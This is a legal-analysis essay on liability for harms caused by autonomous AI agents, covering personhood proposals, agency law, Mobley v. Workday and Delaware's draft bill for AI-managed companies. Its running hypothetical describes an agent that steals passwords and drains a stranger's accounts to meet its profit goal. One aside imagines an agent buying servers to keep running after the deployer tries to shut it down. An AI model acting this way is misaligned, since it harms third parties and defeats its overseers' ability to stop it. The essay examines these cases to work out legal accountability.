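A more practical argument is that personhood would reduce the cost of suing. The manufacturer may not know whether the theft resulted from the developer's training, the deployer's instructions or an intermediate firm's changes to the model. If the agent were a person with a fund, the manufacturer could sue it, collect, and leave the firms to argue among themselves. This advantage does not require exclusive liability and may not require personhood. Motor insurance already gives accident victims someone to claim from, and Parliament's resolution suggested an equivalent for robots that would take account of every party in the chain.

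Some supporters hope that an AI with something to lose would obey the law. Alexander and colleagues cite a pilot in which the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered incentives to Anthropic's model Claude and donated to a charity it chose. Alexander and colleagues suggest that such incentives would be more stable if Claude could hold assets in its own name.

Critics answer that software can't suffer from punishment as people do. A fine hurts people because they wanted the money for something else, and prison hurts them because their lives are short. Chesterman mentions writers who would put robots on trial for crimes and sentence them to reprogramming or destruction. But a court could order an owner to repair or scrap a dangerous machine without trying the machine itself.

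Whether a damages award would deter an agent depends on how its developer trained it. If training made the agent protect its balance, it might avoid theft, or it might learn to hide theft better. The charity pilot doesn't show which would happen, because it used a reward for cooperation rather than a threat of loss. If the aim is to change the training, it is simpler to put the financial pressure on the developer, who controls the training.

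Protecting innovation is the only benefit that depends on shielding firms from liability. Lima and Cha write that holding existing companies liable might promote safety in the short term but hurt innovation and adoption in the long run. Yet they report that Volvo promised to accept full liability for its self-driving cars, presumably to reassure buyers. VDMA's unenthusiastic response in 2016 also suggests that manufacturers were not eager for electronic persons, although VDMA was responding to the whole package of proposals.

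### Banteka's inverted scale

Nadia Banteka, an American law professor, argues that an AI should have less legal capacity as it becomes more autonomous, largely because of the effect on developers. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a blog post that misspells the name but quotes Banteka's book chapter, explains the reasoning.

On an ordinary sliding scale, an AI that shows more autonomy, awareness or intention gets more rights and duties, which better protects its developer from liability. In the post's example, the developer could be liable if a chatbot tells a user how to bring down an electricity grid and the user does it, but not if a later, more autonomous model attacks the grid by itself. The developer would then have a financial reason to release the more dangerous model.

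Banteka would invert the scale, giving an AI fewer rights and obligations as its autonomy increases. A highly autonomous model could not then be held liable in its developer's place, so the developer would have a reason to test it thoroughly before release. Firms would also have a reason to play down their systems' independence in court, instead of exaggerating it as they would on the ordinary scale.

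Narrower legal capacity removes a shield, but the manufacturer would still have to win its case against the developer before the developer paid. The inverted scale also gives the widest capacity to the simplest systems, which have the least use for it. The blog post also raises the problem of a model whose developer is bankrupt, unknown or itself an AI. Victims of such a model would have nobody to claim from, because there would be no developer to sue and the model would have hardly any legal capacity of its own.

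A legislature could instead address the same incentive by making wider legal status conditional on technical standards and compulsory insurance. A firm would then get no protection merely because its system was autonomous. Courts are unlikely to adopt either scheme on their own. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier survey of American decisions, also by Banteka, that found little support among judges for expanding legal personhood.

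### Empty accounts and lost incentives

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that a legislature could create electronic persons but advised against it. They concluded that the difficulty of holding such persons to account outweighed the doubtful moral interests the status might protect. Chesterman's warning about the self-driving car that owns nothing draws on their article. Chesterman adds that engineers and developers could program autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over it.

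A similar case involved the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council was a legal person separate from its members and that the members did not owe its debts.

Supporters of electronic personhood can reply, as Solum did, that the AI could carry insurance, and a statute could make that compulsory. Insurance would answer the objection up to the limit of the policy. But a firm would have to pay the premiums until the AI earned enough to pay its own, and a legislature could just as well require the firm to insure its own liability.

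Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics, told Gizmodo that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". The developer decides how to train a model and how long to test it, and the deployer decides which tools and accounts it can use. If a $2,000 monitor would reduce the expected loss from theft by $9,000, a deployer that might have to pay for a theft has good reason to buy it. If the victim can sue only the agent, the deployer saves $2,000 by not buying the monitor, and the agent cannot buy one unless somebody has given it the money and the authority.

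Insurance could restore some of the incentive to take precautions if insurers charged less for agents with monitors. Insurers would need to know which precautions work. Because they pay only up to the policy limit, they would also undervalue precautions against the largest losses.

### Which copy owes the money

A lawsuit against an AI also depends on knowing which AI to sue. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run many copies at once. Alexander and colleagues point out that even a single running copy may run on servers in several cities or countries. Developers also keep updating their models, so it can be unclear whether the system being sued is the one that caused the harm.

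Suppose the deployer runs a thousand copies and one of them robs the manufacturer. If each copy is a separate person, the deployer can spread its money thinly among them and delete the one that gets sued. If all the copies are one person, a single theft can empty the fund meant to compensate the other copies' victims. If the person is the weights, a stranger who downloads them could run up debts for an agent in another country.

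Alexander and colleagues observe that legislators can stipulate by statute which software, hardware and outputs belong to a fictional person, so they do not have to discover what an AI really is. Legislators might, for instance, treat all the copies that one deployer runs under one registration as a single person with a single account. This would be workable, but the liable person would be little more than a registered account with some software attached. Alexander and colleagues compare a fictional person for Claude to a subsidiary of Anthropic.

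### Fictional personhood and legal identity

That comparison follows from the distinction between fictional and natural persons. Alexander and colleagues argue that much of the debate confuses the two. No physical thing is identical to a fictional person. Their example is a grandfather who runs an art supply business. A court can dissolve the business but not the grandfather. Similarly, if a legislature created a fictional person for an AI, that person would not be the AI. The AI would remain an object and would not even have the right to control the legal person that bore its name.

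The alternative is legal identity, the status that states recognise in humans, usually by registering a birth. It brings rights that a state cannot simply repeal, such as the right to life and the right not to be enslaved. Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour this status for some future systems with humanlike abilities, while keeping today's systems as objects. Their reasons come mainly from family law and the law of slavery. If people began to marry companion robots, for example, courts would have to make sense of a spouse that cannot legally consent to anything. Alexander and colleagues accept that a fictional person might be enough for a tort suit, where the aim is to have the right kind of defendant.

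The choice between treating an AI agent as a fictional person and giving it legal identity would affect liability. A legislature can require a fictional person to hold minimum capital, and a court can dissolve it or disregard its separate legal status when its owners abuse it. If an agent had legal identity, it would be much harder to justify deleting it for failing to pay its debts, and the deployer could not own it. The deployer would be more like its employer, and the developer more like the parent of an adult child, who is not usually liable for the child's wrongs. Legal identity offers the AI the most, but it could also give the developer the best argument for avoiding all liability. Alexander and colleagues expect that legislatures could keep developers liable through insurance, licensing and other rules, but legislatures would have to choose to do so.

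### Whom the public blames

Gabriel Lima, Meeyoung Cha and two co-authors surveyed 3,315 people online for *Explaining the Punishment Gap of AI and Robots* (2020). Participants considered AI systems and robots responsible for their actions and worthy of punishment, although they attributed no mental state to them. They did not expect the punishment to achieve its usual purposes. They were also unwilling to let the systems own assets, so an electronic person that met these preferences would be liable but have no money.

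People may blame a firm less when a machine is involved. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. The participants included technology workers and a roughly representative sample of the public. They felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and they were less inclined to hold the company responsible and less likely to find it legally liable.

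The researchers attributed the difference to motive: people are less inclined to see prejudice in an algorithm than in a human. That explanation may not apply to a theft or a brake failure, and the studies did not test a law that made the algorithm itself liable. But they suggest that a firm could benefit from blaming its software in front of a jury even if the software is not a legal person.

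## Treating the model as an agent of the company

Suppose the deployer in the $100 million case took every reasonable precaution. The manufacturer would lose its negligence suit because it could not prove carelessness. But if a human trader employed by the deployer had emptied the accounts on the same instructions, the deployer might owe the whole sum, however carefully it had hired and watched the trader. Some legal scholars therefore want courts to treat an AI model as a company's agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. Having an agent usually increases a company's legal liability, though the word may suggest that the AI is independent and should answer for itself.

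### Principals, employees and contractors

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that American judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. Both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. A client and a lawyer have this relationship, as do a shop owner and a sales assistant.

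An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. An agent has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. If a shop puts somebody in uniform behind the till, it may have to honour a discount they offer, even if the manager has privately forbidden discounts. Apparent authority might help a customer whom an airline's chatbot has misled about fares. It does not help the manufacturer, which never dealt with the AI agent. Actual authority is also unlikely to help, because an instruction to make money almost certainly does not authorise the agent to rob someone.

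The manufacturer needs to rely on the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment. The employer is liable even if it took care itself, but the employee must have done something wrong. An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work, such as driving a delivery route, but not when pursuing a purpose that has nothing to do with the employer, such as taking the delivery van on holiday. Forbidding an act does not by itself free the employer from liability for it.

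An independent contractor, such as a plumber, runs a separate business and decides how to do the job. The person who hires a contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs, partly because the contractor is better placed to prevent accidents, insure against them and include the cost in the price. But a hirer who carelessly picks an incompetent contractor is liable for that carelessness. Even a careful hirer can be liable if the work is inherently dangerous, like demolition with explosives, or if the law imposes a duty that the hirer cannot delegate, like a shop's duty in many places to keep its premises safe for customers.

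### How much control a deployer has

Courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by asking whether the hirer has the right to control how the work is done, as well as the result. They also consider who supplies the tools and whether the worker runs their own business.

A deployer can rewrite an AI agent's instructions at any moment, take away its tools, read a log of its actions and switch it off. Few human employees are under such close control. But the deployer cannot see why the model chose one step over another, and it may not have time to approve each step.

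*Algorithm as Agent*, by Cheng-chi Chang (2026, not the Chang who wrote with Mukherjee), addresses a similar difficulty with hiring software, whose decision rules employers cannot inspect. Chang relies on the Restatement's distinction between having a right of control and using it. An employer that can reconfigure the software, audit or override its results, or end the contract has kept a right of control, even if it never uses it. Calling the other party an "independent contractor" in the contract does not settle the matter either. Chang's argument concerns the company that supplies the software, but it seems to apply at least as well to a model that a deployer runs itself.

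The other signs also suggest that a model is much more like an employee than a contractor, if it has to be one or the other. It has no business of its own and only the tools somebody gives it. It cannot raise its price to cover the cost of accidents, so the usual reason for sparing people who hire contractors from liability does not apply.

### An agent that is not a person

The obstacle is that the law normally requires an agent to be a person. Under a comment in the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent. The UK taskforce rejected vicarious liability for the acts of AI for the same reason. Diamantis (2021) states more generally in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that liability requires an injurious act and that, in law, only people act.

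This obstacle can be overcome. Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet, as Mukherjee and Chang recount, a master owed the full debt on a deal he had ordered a slave to make, and could owe up to the value of the slave's fund on other deals. Legislatures have done something comparable for contracts. A Connecticut statute, for example, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing.

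In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, and treat the people and companies that use them as their principals. Courts would either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or judge its use by an objective standard such as reasonable care. They argue that the law looks into a defendant's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. For instance, people might censor themselves if every false statement about a politician could lead to damages. Today's programs, they say, have no liberty to protect. They also argue that a company should not owe less care because it has replaced a human agent with an AI.

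Under this approach, the manufacturer could show that the theft was intentional by proving that draining a stranger's account foreseeably deprives the owner of the money. It is less clear whether a careful deployer would then have to pay. Ayres and Balkin cite employers' liability for their employees, which does not require the employer to be at fault, but they also say the deployer has a duty of reasonable care. In their example of a chatbot that falsely claims a real person committed crimes, the designers are liable only if they designed or trained the model negligently.

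Diamantis, who had earlier joined Bryson and Grant in advising against electronic persons, offers a more definite rule in *Employed Algorithms*. Under this rule, a corporation "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The corporation should then be liable for the algorithm's harms as if a human employee had caused them. The manufacturer would have to prove control, benefit and a wrong of the kind for which employers are liable, but not that the deployer was careless. The deployer probably meets the conditions of control and benefit, because it set the agent's task and would have kept any profits.

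This would remove the incentive that worries Schneier, which is to replace employees with AI partly to avoid liability. But in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) sets out criteria for employer-style liability schemes, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most of the available schemes fail them.

Mukherjee and Chang's Operational Agency uses the AI's goals, predictions and safeguards as proxies for intent, foresight and care, so it does not depend on an employer-employee relationship. The manufacturer might produce logs showing that the agent started looking for bank passwords after its trades failed, that it predicted its plan would get money from other people's accounts, and that nothing stopped it from using stolen passwords. A court could then use a graph of the links between the developer, deployer, user and any firm that modified the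 model to help divide the blame. This could make negligence much easier to prove, but it is meant to trace human fault, so it would not help the manufacturer against firms that were not at fault.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that attributing an AI's conduct to people or firms achieves the practical results expected of personhood, without making the AI a person. They would have courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Attribution is better for the manufacturer than a claim against an AI agent with no money.

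Not everyone would treat users as principals. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, wants to shield end users from negligence claims and hold them liable only for intentional or reckless misuse, arguing that the technology is too complex and unpredictable for them. Pearson's example is an elderly blogger who unknowingly repeats an AI's false accusation, sees the post go viral and faces defamation suits. Pearson's argument is a good reason to be lenient with the blogger, but a weaker reason to protect a business that runs an agent for profit, can restrict its tools and can buy insurance. The blogger would probably avoid liability under Diamantis's test anyway, since someone who only types questions has little control over the model.

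### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case on AI and agency is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

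The federal statutes Mobley relied on define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday replied that it only sold software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the suit proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews. She allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, whatever their purpose. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find workers for employers.

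The agent in this theory is Workday, not its software. Workday is a company that Mobley can sue and that can pay damages. Some of the language around the case blurs this distinction. Judge Lin wrote that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one", and Chang concludes that "the algorithm was always the agent", although Chang's legal argument is about vendors.

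The case also shows how agency can add a defendant. Judge Lin imagined a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the vendor were liable as their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Workday argued that an earlier ruling protecting individual supervisors from liability also protected it. Judge Lin disagreed, partly because customers allegedly lacked tight control over Workday and its tools, so making Workday liable would not merely duplicate the employers' liability. The software's alleged independence from the employers therefore counted against the vendor, whereas a firm that argues its AI acted on its own hopes the AI's independence will protect it.

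Selling software does not by itself make a vendor an agent. If an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40 from a list, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. The vendor of software that recommends candidates to a human recruiter is harder to classify. Chang would call that vendor an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendations.

The case is still far from a final judgment. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says the allegations are false and its tools do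 not make hiring decisions. Around that time, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, one ruling let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, and another denied it an early appeal on whether the age statute allows disparate-impact claims by job applicants. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that it does not, as HR Dive notes.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue as a class and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It adds that 112 employers had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from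 both groups. If that is right, the plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that employers handed the decision to Workday. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday was in fact an agent or that its software discriminated.

*Mobley* does not directly help the robbed manufacturer, because it interprets employment statutes that expressly cover agents. California has extended the same approach in its employment regulations, which since October 2025 have defined an agent as a person who exercises an employer's traditional functions, including through an automated decision system. The agent is again a person and not the software.

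### The $100 million case, worked twice

Suppose a court treats the AI agent as the deployer's employee. The manufacturer must prove that taking the money would have been a wrong if a human had done it, which is easy, and that the agent acted within the scope of its employment. The deployer would reply that it told the agent to make money, not to steal it, and courts do sometimes put serious crimes outside the scope of employment, especially when the employee had a private motive. But this agent stole in pursuit of the goal the deployer had given it. It has no living expenses, so it lacks the usual motive of a human clerk who steals for personal use. The deployer's argument would be stronger if the agent had spent the money on servers to keep itself running after the deployer tried to shut it down.

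If the manufacturer wins this point, the deployer owes the full $100 million, even if it had installed the best available monitor. If the deployer has only $5 million, the manufacturer collects that and has to seek the other $95 million from the developer by proving negligence or a product defect. An employer can sometimes recover its loss from the employee, but the deployer can't recover anything from the model because the model owns nothing.

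Holding a careful firm liable need not stop useful deployments, though it may seem harsh. In the earlier example, a deployment worth $50,000 still carried an expected loss of $1,000 after the firm installed a monitor. Under negligence, strangers such as the manufacturer bear that loss. If the firm were liable as an employer is, it would pay the $1,000 on average, or somewhat more if it bought insurance, and would still go ahead. It would drop only deployments worth less than the harm they could be expected to cause.

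If the court treats the agent as an independent contractor, the agent owes the money. But the manufacturer cannot sue the agent, and even if a legislature had made it an electronic person, the manufacturer could collect no more than the agent owned.

The manufacturer could hold the deployer liable only under one of the exceptions. The most promising is careless selection, which would apply if the deployer chose a model known for breaking into networks or skipped checks that a sensible firm would make. The exception for inherently dangerous work would be harder to establish because trading is not dangerous in the way demolition is, though the manufacturer could describe the work as releasing an autonomous agent onto the internet. The exception for duties that cannot be delegated would probably not apply, because the deployer had no prior relationship with the manufacturer. A careful deployer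 would therefore most likely not have to pay anything.

For the deployer, this is close to the result under ordinary negligence law, which treats the model as a tool. The contractor label might even leave the manufacturer worse off. People who use a tool must use it carefully, but people who hire a contractor usually don't have to supervise how the contractor works, so a deployer that never looked at its agent's logs would be much better off if the agent counted as a contractor.

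### Two possible principals

The discussion so far has treated the deployer as the principal because the deployer set the task. But the developer trained the model and may have had more influence over how the model tried to make money.

Courts have faced a similar problem with workers whom one firm lends to another. In a British case from the 1940s, the harbour authority in Liverpool hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured somebody. Although the contract described the driver as the hirer's servant, the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, because the hirer could tell the driver which cargo to move but not how to work the crane. By that reasoning, the manufacturer could argue that the developer remained the model's employer, regardless of its contract with the deployer.

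The developer would answer that training somebody does not make you their employer. A university, for example, is not liable when a graduate embezzles. That answer is fair if the developer's role ended with training, but less convincing if the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor, update and suspend it and charge for every use. The developer then has a good deal of control over the model and benefit from it, which are the two things that Diamantis's test requires.

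A court may find more than one principal. In 2005 the English Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for the same worker's negligence and divided the cost equally, because both had been entitled to control what he was doing. If a court did the same here, the manufacturer could claim the full $100 million from either firm, and the two firms would then split it equally if both could pay. Ayres and Balkin would instead make each firm's duty depend on its part in producing the system, at least in their defamation example. Under that approach, a developer that had trained and tested its model well might owe nothing. If a company run by an AI had deployed the agent, the manufacturer might also try to treat the company's owner as a principal. Delaware's draft bill would limit claims of that kind.

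The developer's position is strongest if it published the model's weights and the deployer downloaded them. Chang concludes that the publisher of a hiring model is not the agent of an employer that runs the model itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. In the $100 million case, describing the developer as the AI agent's principal would be just as hard, since the developer could neither see what the agent was doing nor switch it off. The deployer would be the only principal, and the manufacturer could recover from the developer only by proving that the developer itself was negligent or its product was defective.

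## How Delaware's AI-run company would work

Delaware's draft bill would let an AI agent formally manage a company. Some scholars think existing law already permits this, an argument that predates the bill.

### Companies without people

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to put software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business whose owners are called members. One person forms the company as its only member and writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, that requires the company to do whatever the software decides. The member then transfers the software and some money to the company and resigns. The company now has no members, but if it survives, it can still own property, make contracts and be sued.

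Whether an LLC could survive without members is disputed. Under the uniform statute on which many states base their LLC law, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that an operating agreement can override. Critics reply that the 90 days are meant to give people time to find a new member, for instance after a death, and that no legislature meant to create companies that nobody owns. Bayern also described a variant in which two companies are each other's only member, so neither is ever without one. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement.

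If the device works, somebody harmed by the software could sue the company, but the company would have no owner who could add money or switch the software off. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, saw a wider danger. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicted that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that humans control. American states generally do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones software runs. LoPucki also doubted that any one government could restrain such companies, because governments compete for registrations and a company can quickly move to another state or country.

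John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, and Daniel Gervais, later his co-author on *The Phantom Agent*, wrote about AI-run companies in a 2023 essay in *Science*. They argued that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by an AI agent, according to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). That is a cautious claim, since a law that does not clearly prevent such a company may not allow it either. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, had earlier told the state's AI commission that an AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, as Government Technology reported. Both claims may be right, because hers was about starting a company and the essay's was about running one.

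### Getting into the sandbox

Delaware plans to settle the matter by experiment, using a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try something new under official supervision with some of the usual rules suspended. The Delaware Department of State announced the sandbox in July 2025 in *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), which noted that creating it would require legislation. The resulting draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Chapter 80 would set up the sandbox, and Chapter 81 would create the AIC.

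A firm that wants an AIC must first apply to a committee. Under section 8005, it has to describe what it wants to test, the risks to people who deal with the AIC and to everyone else, and how it would wind the test down. It must prove that it has enough capital and the AIC will too. It also lists every Delaware statute, regulation or licensing requirement from which it wants an exemption. An agency that administers one of those rules can veto the exemption (section 8006(d)). No exemption can cover the state's criminal or consumer protection laws, and under section 8003(d) participants remain liable for civil damages.

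The committee has ten voting members. The secretary of state chairs it, and the attorney general, the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the state's AI commission also sit on it. The governor picks two lawyers and two people with experience of AI, and the secretary of state picks the last two members. The committee has 30 days to decide but can extend the deadline. It must ask whether the applicant understands its own test well enough to monitor and end it while protecting the people the applicant does business with. Nobody can appeal the decision (section 8006(h)).

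The secretary of state's office has ten business days to check the application, consult the agencies and make a recommendation, which is a short time to judge an AI system. The draft does not require the committee to test the agent or hire anyone who could.

### The member and its manager

An approved applicant forms the AIC by filing a certificate that names the company's single owner, called the member, and describes its purpose (section 81-201). The purpose can be anything lawful except banking. According to the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware, a reporter asked the bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled and said "fair enough", then added that no company would do this in the real world.

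Section 81-102(16) allows the member to be a human or one of several kinds of Delaware business. But only an "entity" can apply to the sandbox, and section 8001(8) defines that term to exclude individuals. So during the test period, a human who wants to own an AIC would have to form another company to own it, which would add a second layer of limited liability between the human and the AIC's debts.

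The draft does not allow Bayern's company without members. An AIC that loses its only member must dissolve, and an operating agreement cannot change that rule under section 81-205(d)(8). An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC. It could apparently own an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC, although the committee could refuse that LLC's application.

The member appoints an AI agent as manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". Section 81-301 makes the manager an agent of the AIC in the legal sense. An agent must usually be a person, so the draft counts the AI agent as a "person" wherever the chapter uses that word about a manager. This status does not allow the AI agent to own property or appear in court, powers that belong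 to the company.

The agent would have somewhat less power than its supporters suggest. Under section 81-702, only the member may bring a suit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the AIC can sue at the agent's direction, and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file lawsuits. The member can also change the agent's abilities and training and dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC has no agent, the member can manage the company for up to 30 days while it finds a new one.

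The operating agreement must summarise how the agent works and how its developer trained it. The agent must document every action in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. The sandbox chapter defines records to include all of the agent's inputs and outputs. Section 8010 requires the member to keep the AIC's business records about the test for at least two years after its participation ends.

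These records could greatly help the manufacturer in the $100 million case. Suppose the deployer had formed an AIC to do its trading and the AIC's agent had emptied the manufacturer's accounts. The log should show when the agent began looking for passwords and which transfers it made, but it might not show why the agent did these things, because the draft requires a record only of its actions.

### How much money the company must hold

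An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", which section 81-102(1) defines by five conditions. The company must be able to continue as a going concern, have sufficient capital for its kind of business, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a "minimum capital amount", and its cash plus any securities it can quickly turn into cash must equal at least that amount.

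Suppose the minimum is $1 million. An AIC has assets worth $3 million, including $1.2 million in cash, and owes $1.5 million. It meets both conditions because its assets exceed the required $2.5 million (its debts plus the minimum) and it has enough cash. If it spends $500,000 of its cash on servers, it still has $3 million in assets but only $700,000 in cash, so it no longer qualifies. It also may not pay its owner money it needs to qualify (section 81-407).

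The draft leaves the minimum to the secretary of state and gives no method for calculating it, such as a multiple of the largest loss the agent could plausibly cause. Liabilities include "contingent" ones, which depend on a future event, but accountants do not usually record a debt for a theft that has not happened. The AIC in the example could therefore satisfy both numerical conditions just before a $100 million robbery. It might still fail the second general condition, since a court could find that $3 million is not sufficient capital for a business that gives an autonomous agent access to the internet. The draft permits insurance but does not require it.

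The member must keep topping up the AIC's capital, and section 81-303 partly shields the member from the AIC's debts.

### What the agent knows and intends

A company has no mind, so courts usually attribute to it what its directors and employees know and intend. Many legal claims depend on the defendant's state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires that the defendant knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If software makes all of a company's decisions, a defendant could argue that nobody at the company knew or intended anything.

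Section 81-103 sets out two presumptions about what an AI agent knows and intends. Under subsection (e), a court would presume that both the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. Under subsection (f), it would presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would reasonably have foreseen. Ayres and Balkin proposed treating intention in much the same way for AI programs in general.

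In the $100 million case, the manufacturer would start with the log, which shows the agent using stolen passwords to make the transfers. A court would presume that the agent knew the accounts belonged to somebody else, because any capable model could work that out. It would also presume that the agent intended both the transfers and the manufacturer's loss, which anyone would have foreseen. The manufacturer therefore would not need an expert to testify about whether a language model can have intentions. Subsection (f) mentions only the agent, but the agent is the AIC's manager, so its intention should count as the company's under ordinary agency law.

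The presumption about knowledge is broad. Subsection (e) covers whatever a model can derive, which is a great deal for a model trained on much of the internet. A human director, by comparison, does not "know" everything that follows from books they once read. Suppose an AIC buys a machine with a fault that a technical manual in the model's training data describes. If the AIC later complains that the seller hid the fault, the seller could reply that the AIC is presumed to have known about it. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut either presumption. An AIC might try to use its logs to show that the agent never put the facts together.

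The presumption about intention is narrower, because it uses a human standard of foresight. In the earlier example, a harmless-looking sentence wrecked the manufacturer's machine tools by triggering an unknown fault in their software. Even if an agent had discovered the fault and exploited it on purpose, an ordinary person would not have foreseen the damage, so subsection (f) would not presume that the agent intended it. The manufacturer would have to prove the intention from the log. Victims would have to prove intention more often as models' abilities further exceeded those of a prudent human.

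The rule would probably be less useful to prosecutors than to private claimants. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that a judge in a criminal trial may not tell jurors that the law presumes that people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts.

Neither presumption applies to the member or the developer. The presumptions would help the manufacturer win against an AIC that owns $3 million, but the manufacturer would have to recover the other $97 million elsewhere.

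### Counterparties and strangers

Section 8007(b) allows an AIC to test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity that enters into transactions with the AIC. Individuals are not entities, so this definition excludes consumers. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the staff. Read literally, the draft would not let Luna sell a candle to a passer-by, and it is unclear whether Luna could hire a human shop assistant.

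Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must tell it who the member is, that the member and the AIC have liability protections, that Delaware does not endorse the product, when the test will end, and how to complain. The AIC must also say that by going ahead, the counterparty accepts Delaware's Court of Chancery, a business court without juries, as the only forum for disputes about the transaction (section 8008).

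These rules give a business a fair chance to protect itself by refusing to deal with the AIC, charging more, or demanding a guarantee from the member. The robbed manufacturer had no such chance, because it never dealt with the AIC and nobody had to tell it anything. Section 81-103(d) even treats outsiders as knowing whatever is in the AIC's public filings, whether or not they have heard of the company.

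The application form asks about risks to people who are not counterparties, but the test that the committee must apply in section 8006(e) refers only to protecting counterparties. Likewise, if a product fails early, section 8010(b) requires the member to report what it did to make sure that no counterparty came to harm. The committee could set conditions that protect other people too, such as limiting the agent's internet access, but the draft leaves that decision to the committee.

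### How a test ends

A participant has 24 months from the day it receives its registration number to finish its test. The sandbox lasts 30 months, so a firm that registers more than six months after the sandbox opens may not get the full period. Each applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its agent. It does not have to demonstrate that ability, and the draft does not give officials their own switch for shutting an agent down.

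The secretary of state, who administers the sandbox, can immediately suspend a participant and order the AIC dissolved. Under section 8009(e), the secretary needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken the law, gone beyond its approved purpose, harmed the state's interests or is about to do so. The participant can appeal to the committee but not to a court. A creditor or the attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that breaks the law, lacks capital or acts outside its stated purpose.

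A dissolved AIC must pay its debts before its owner takes what is left. It can write to known claimants and set a deadline of at least 120 days, and claimants who miss it lose their claims. It can also publish a newspaper notice for other claimants, who then have three years to sue. The owner has to keep the AIC's records for only two years, so someone who discovers the harm in the third year may find that the owner has already deleted them.

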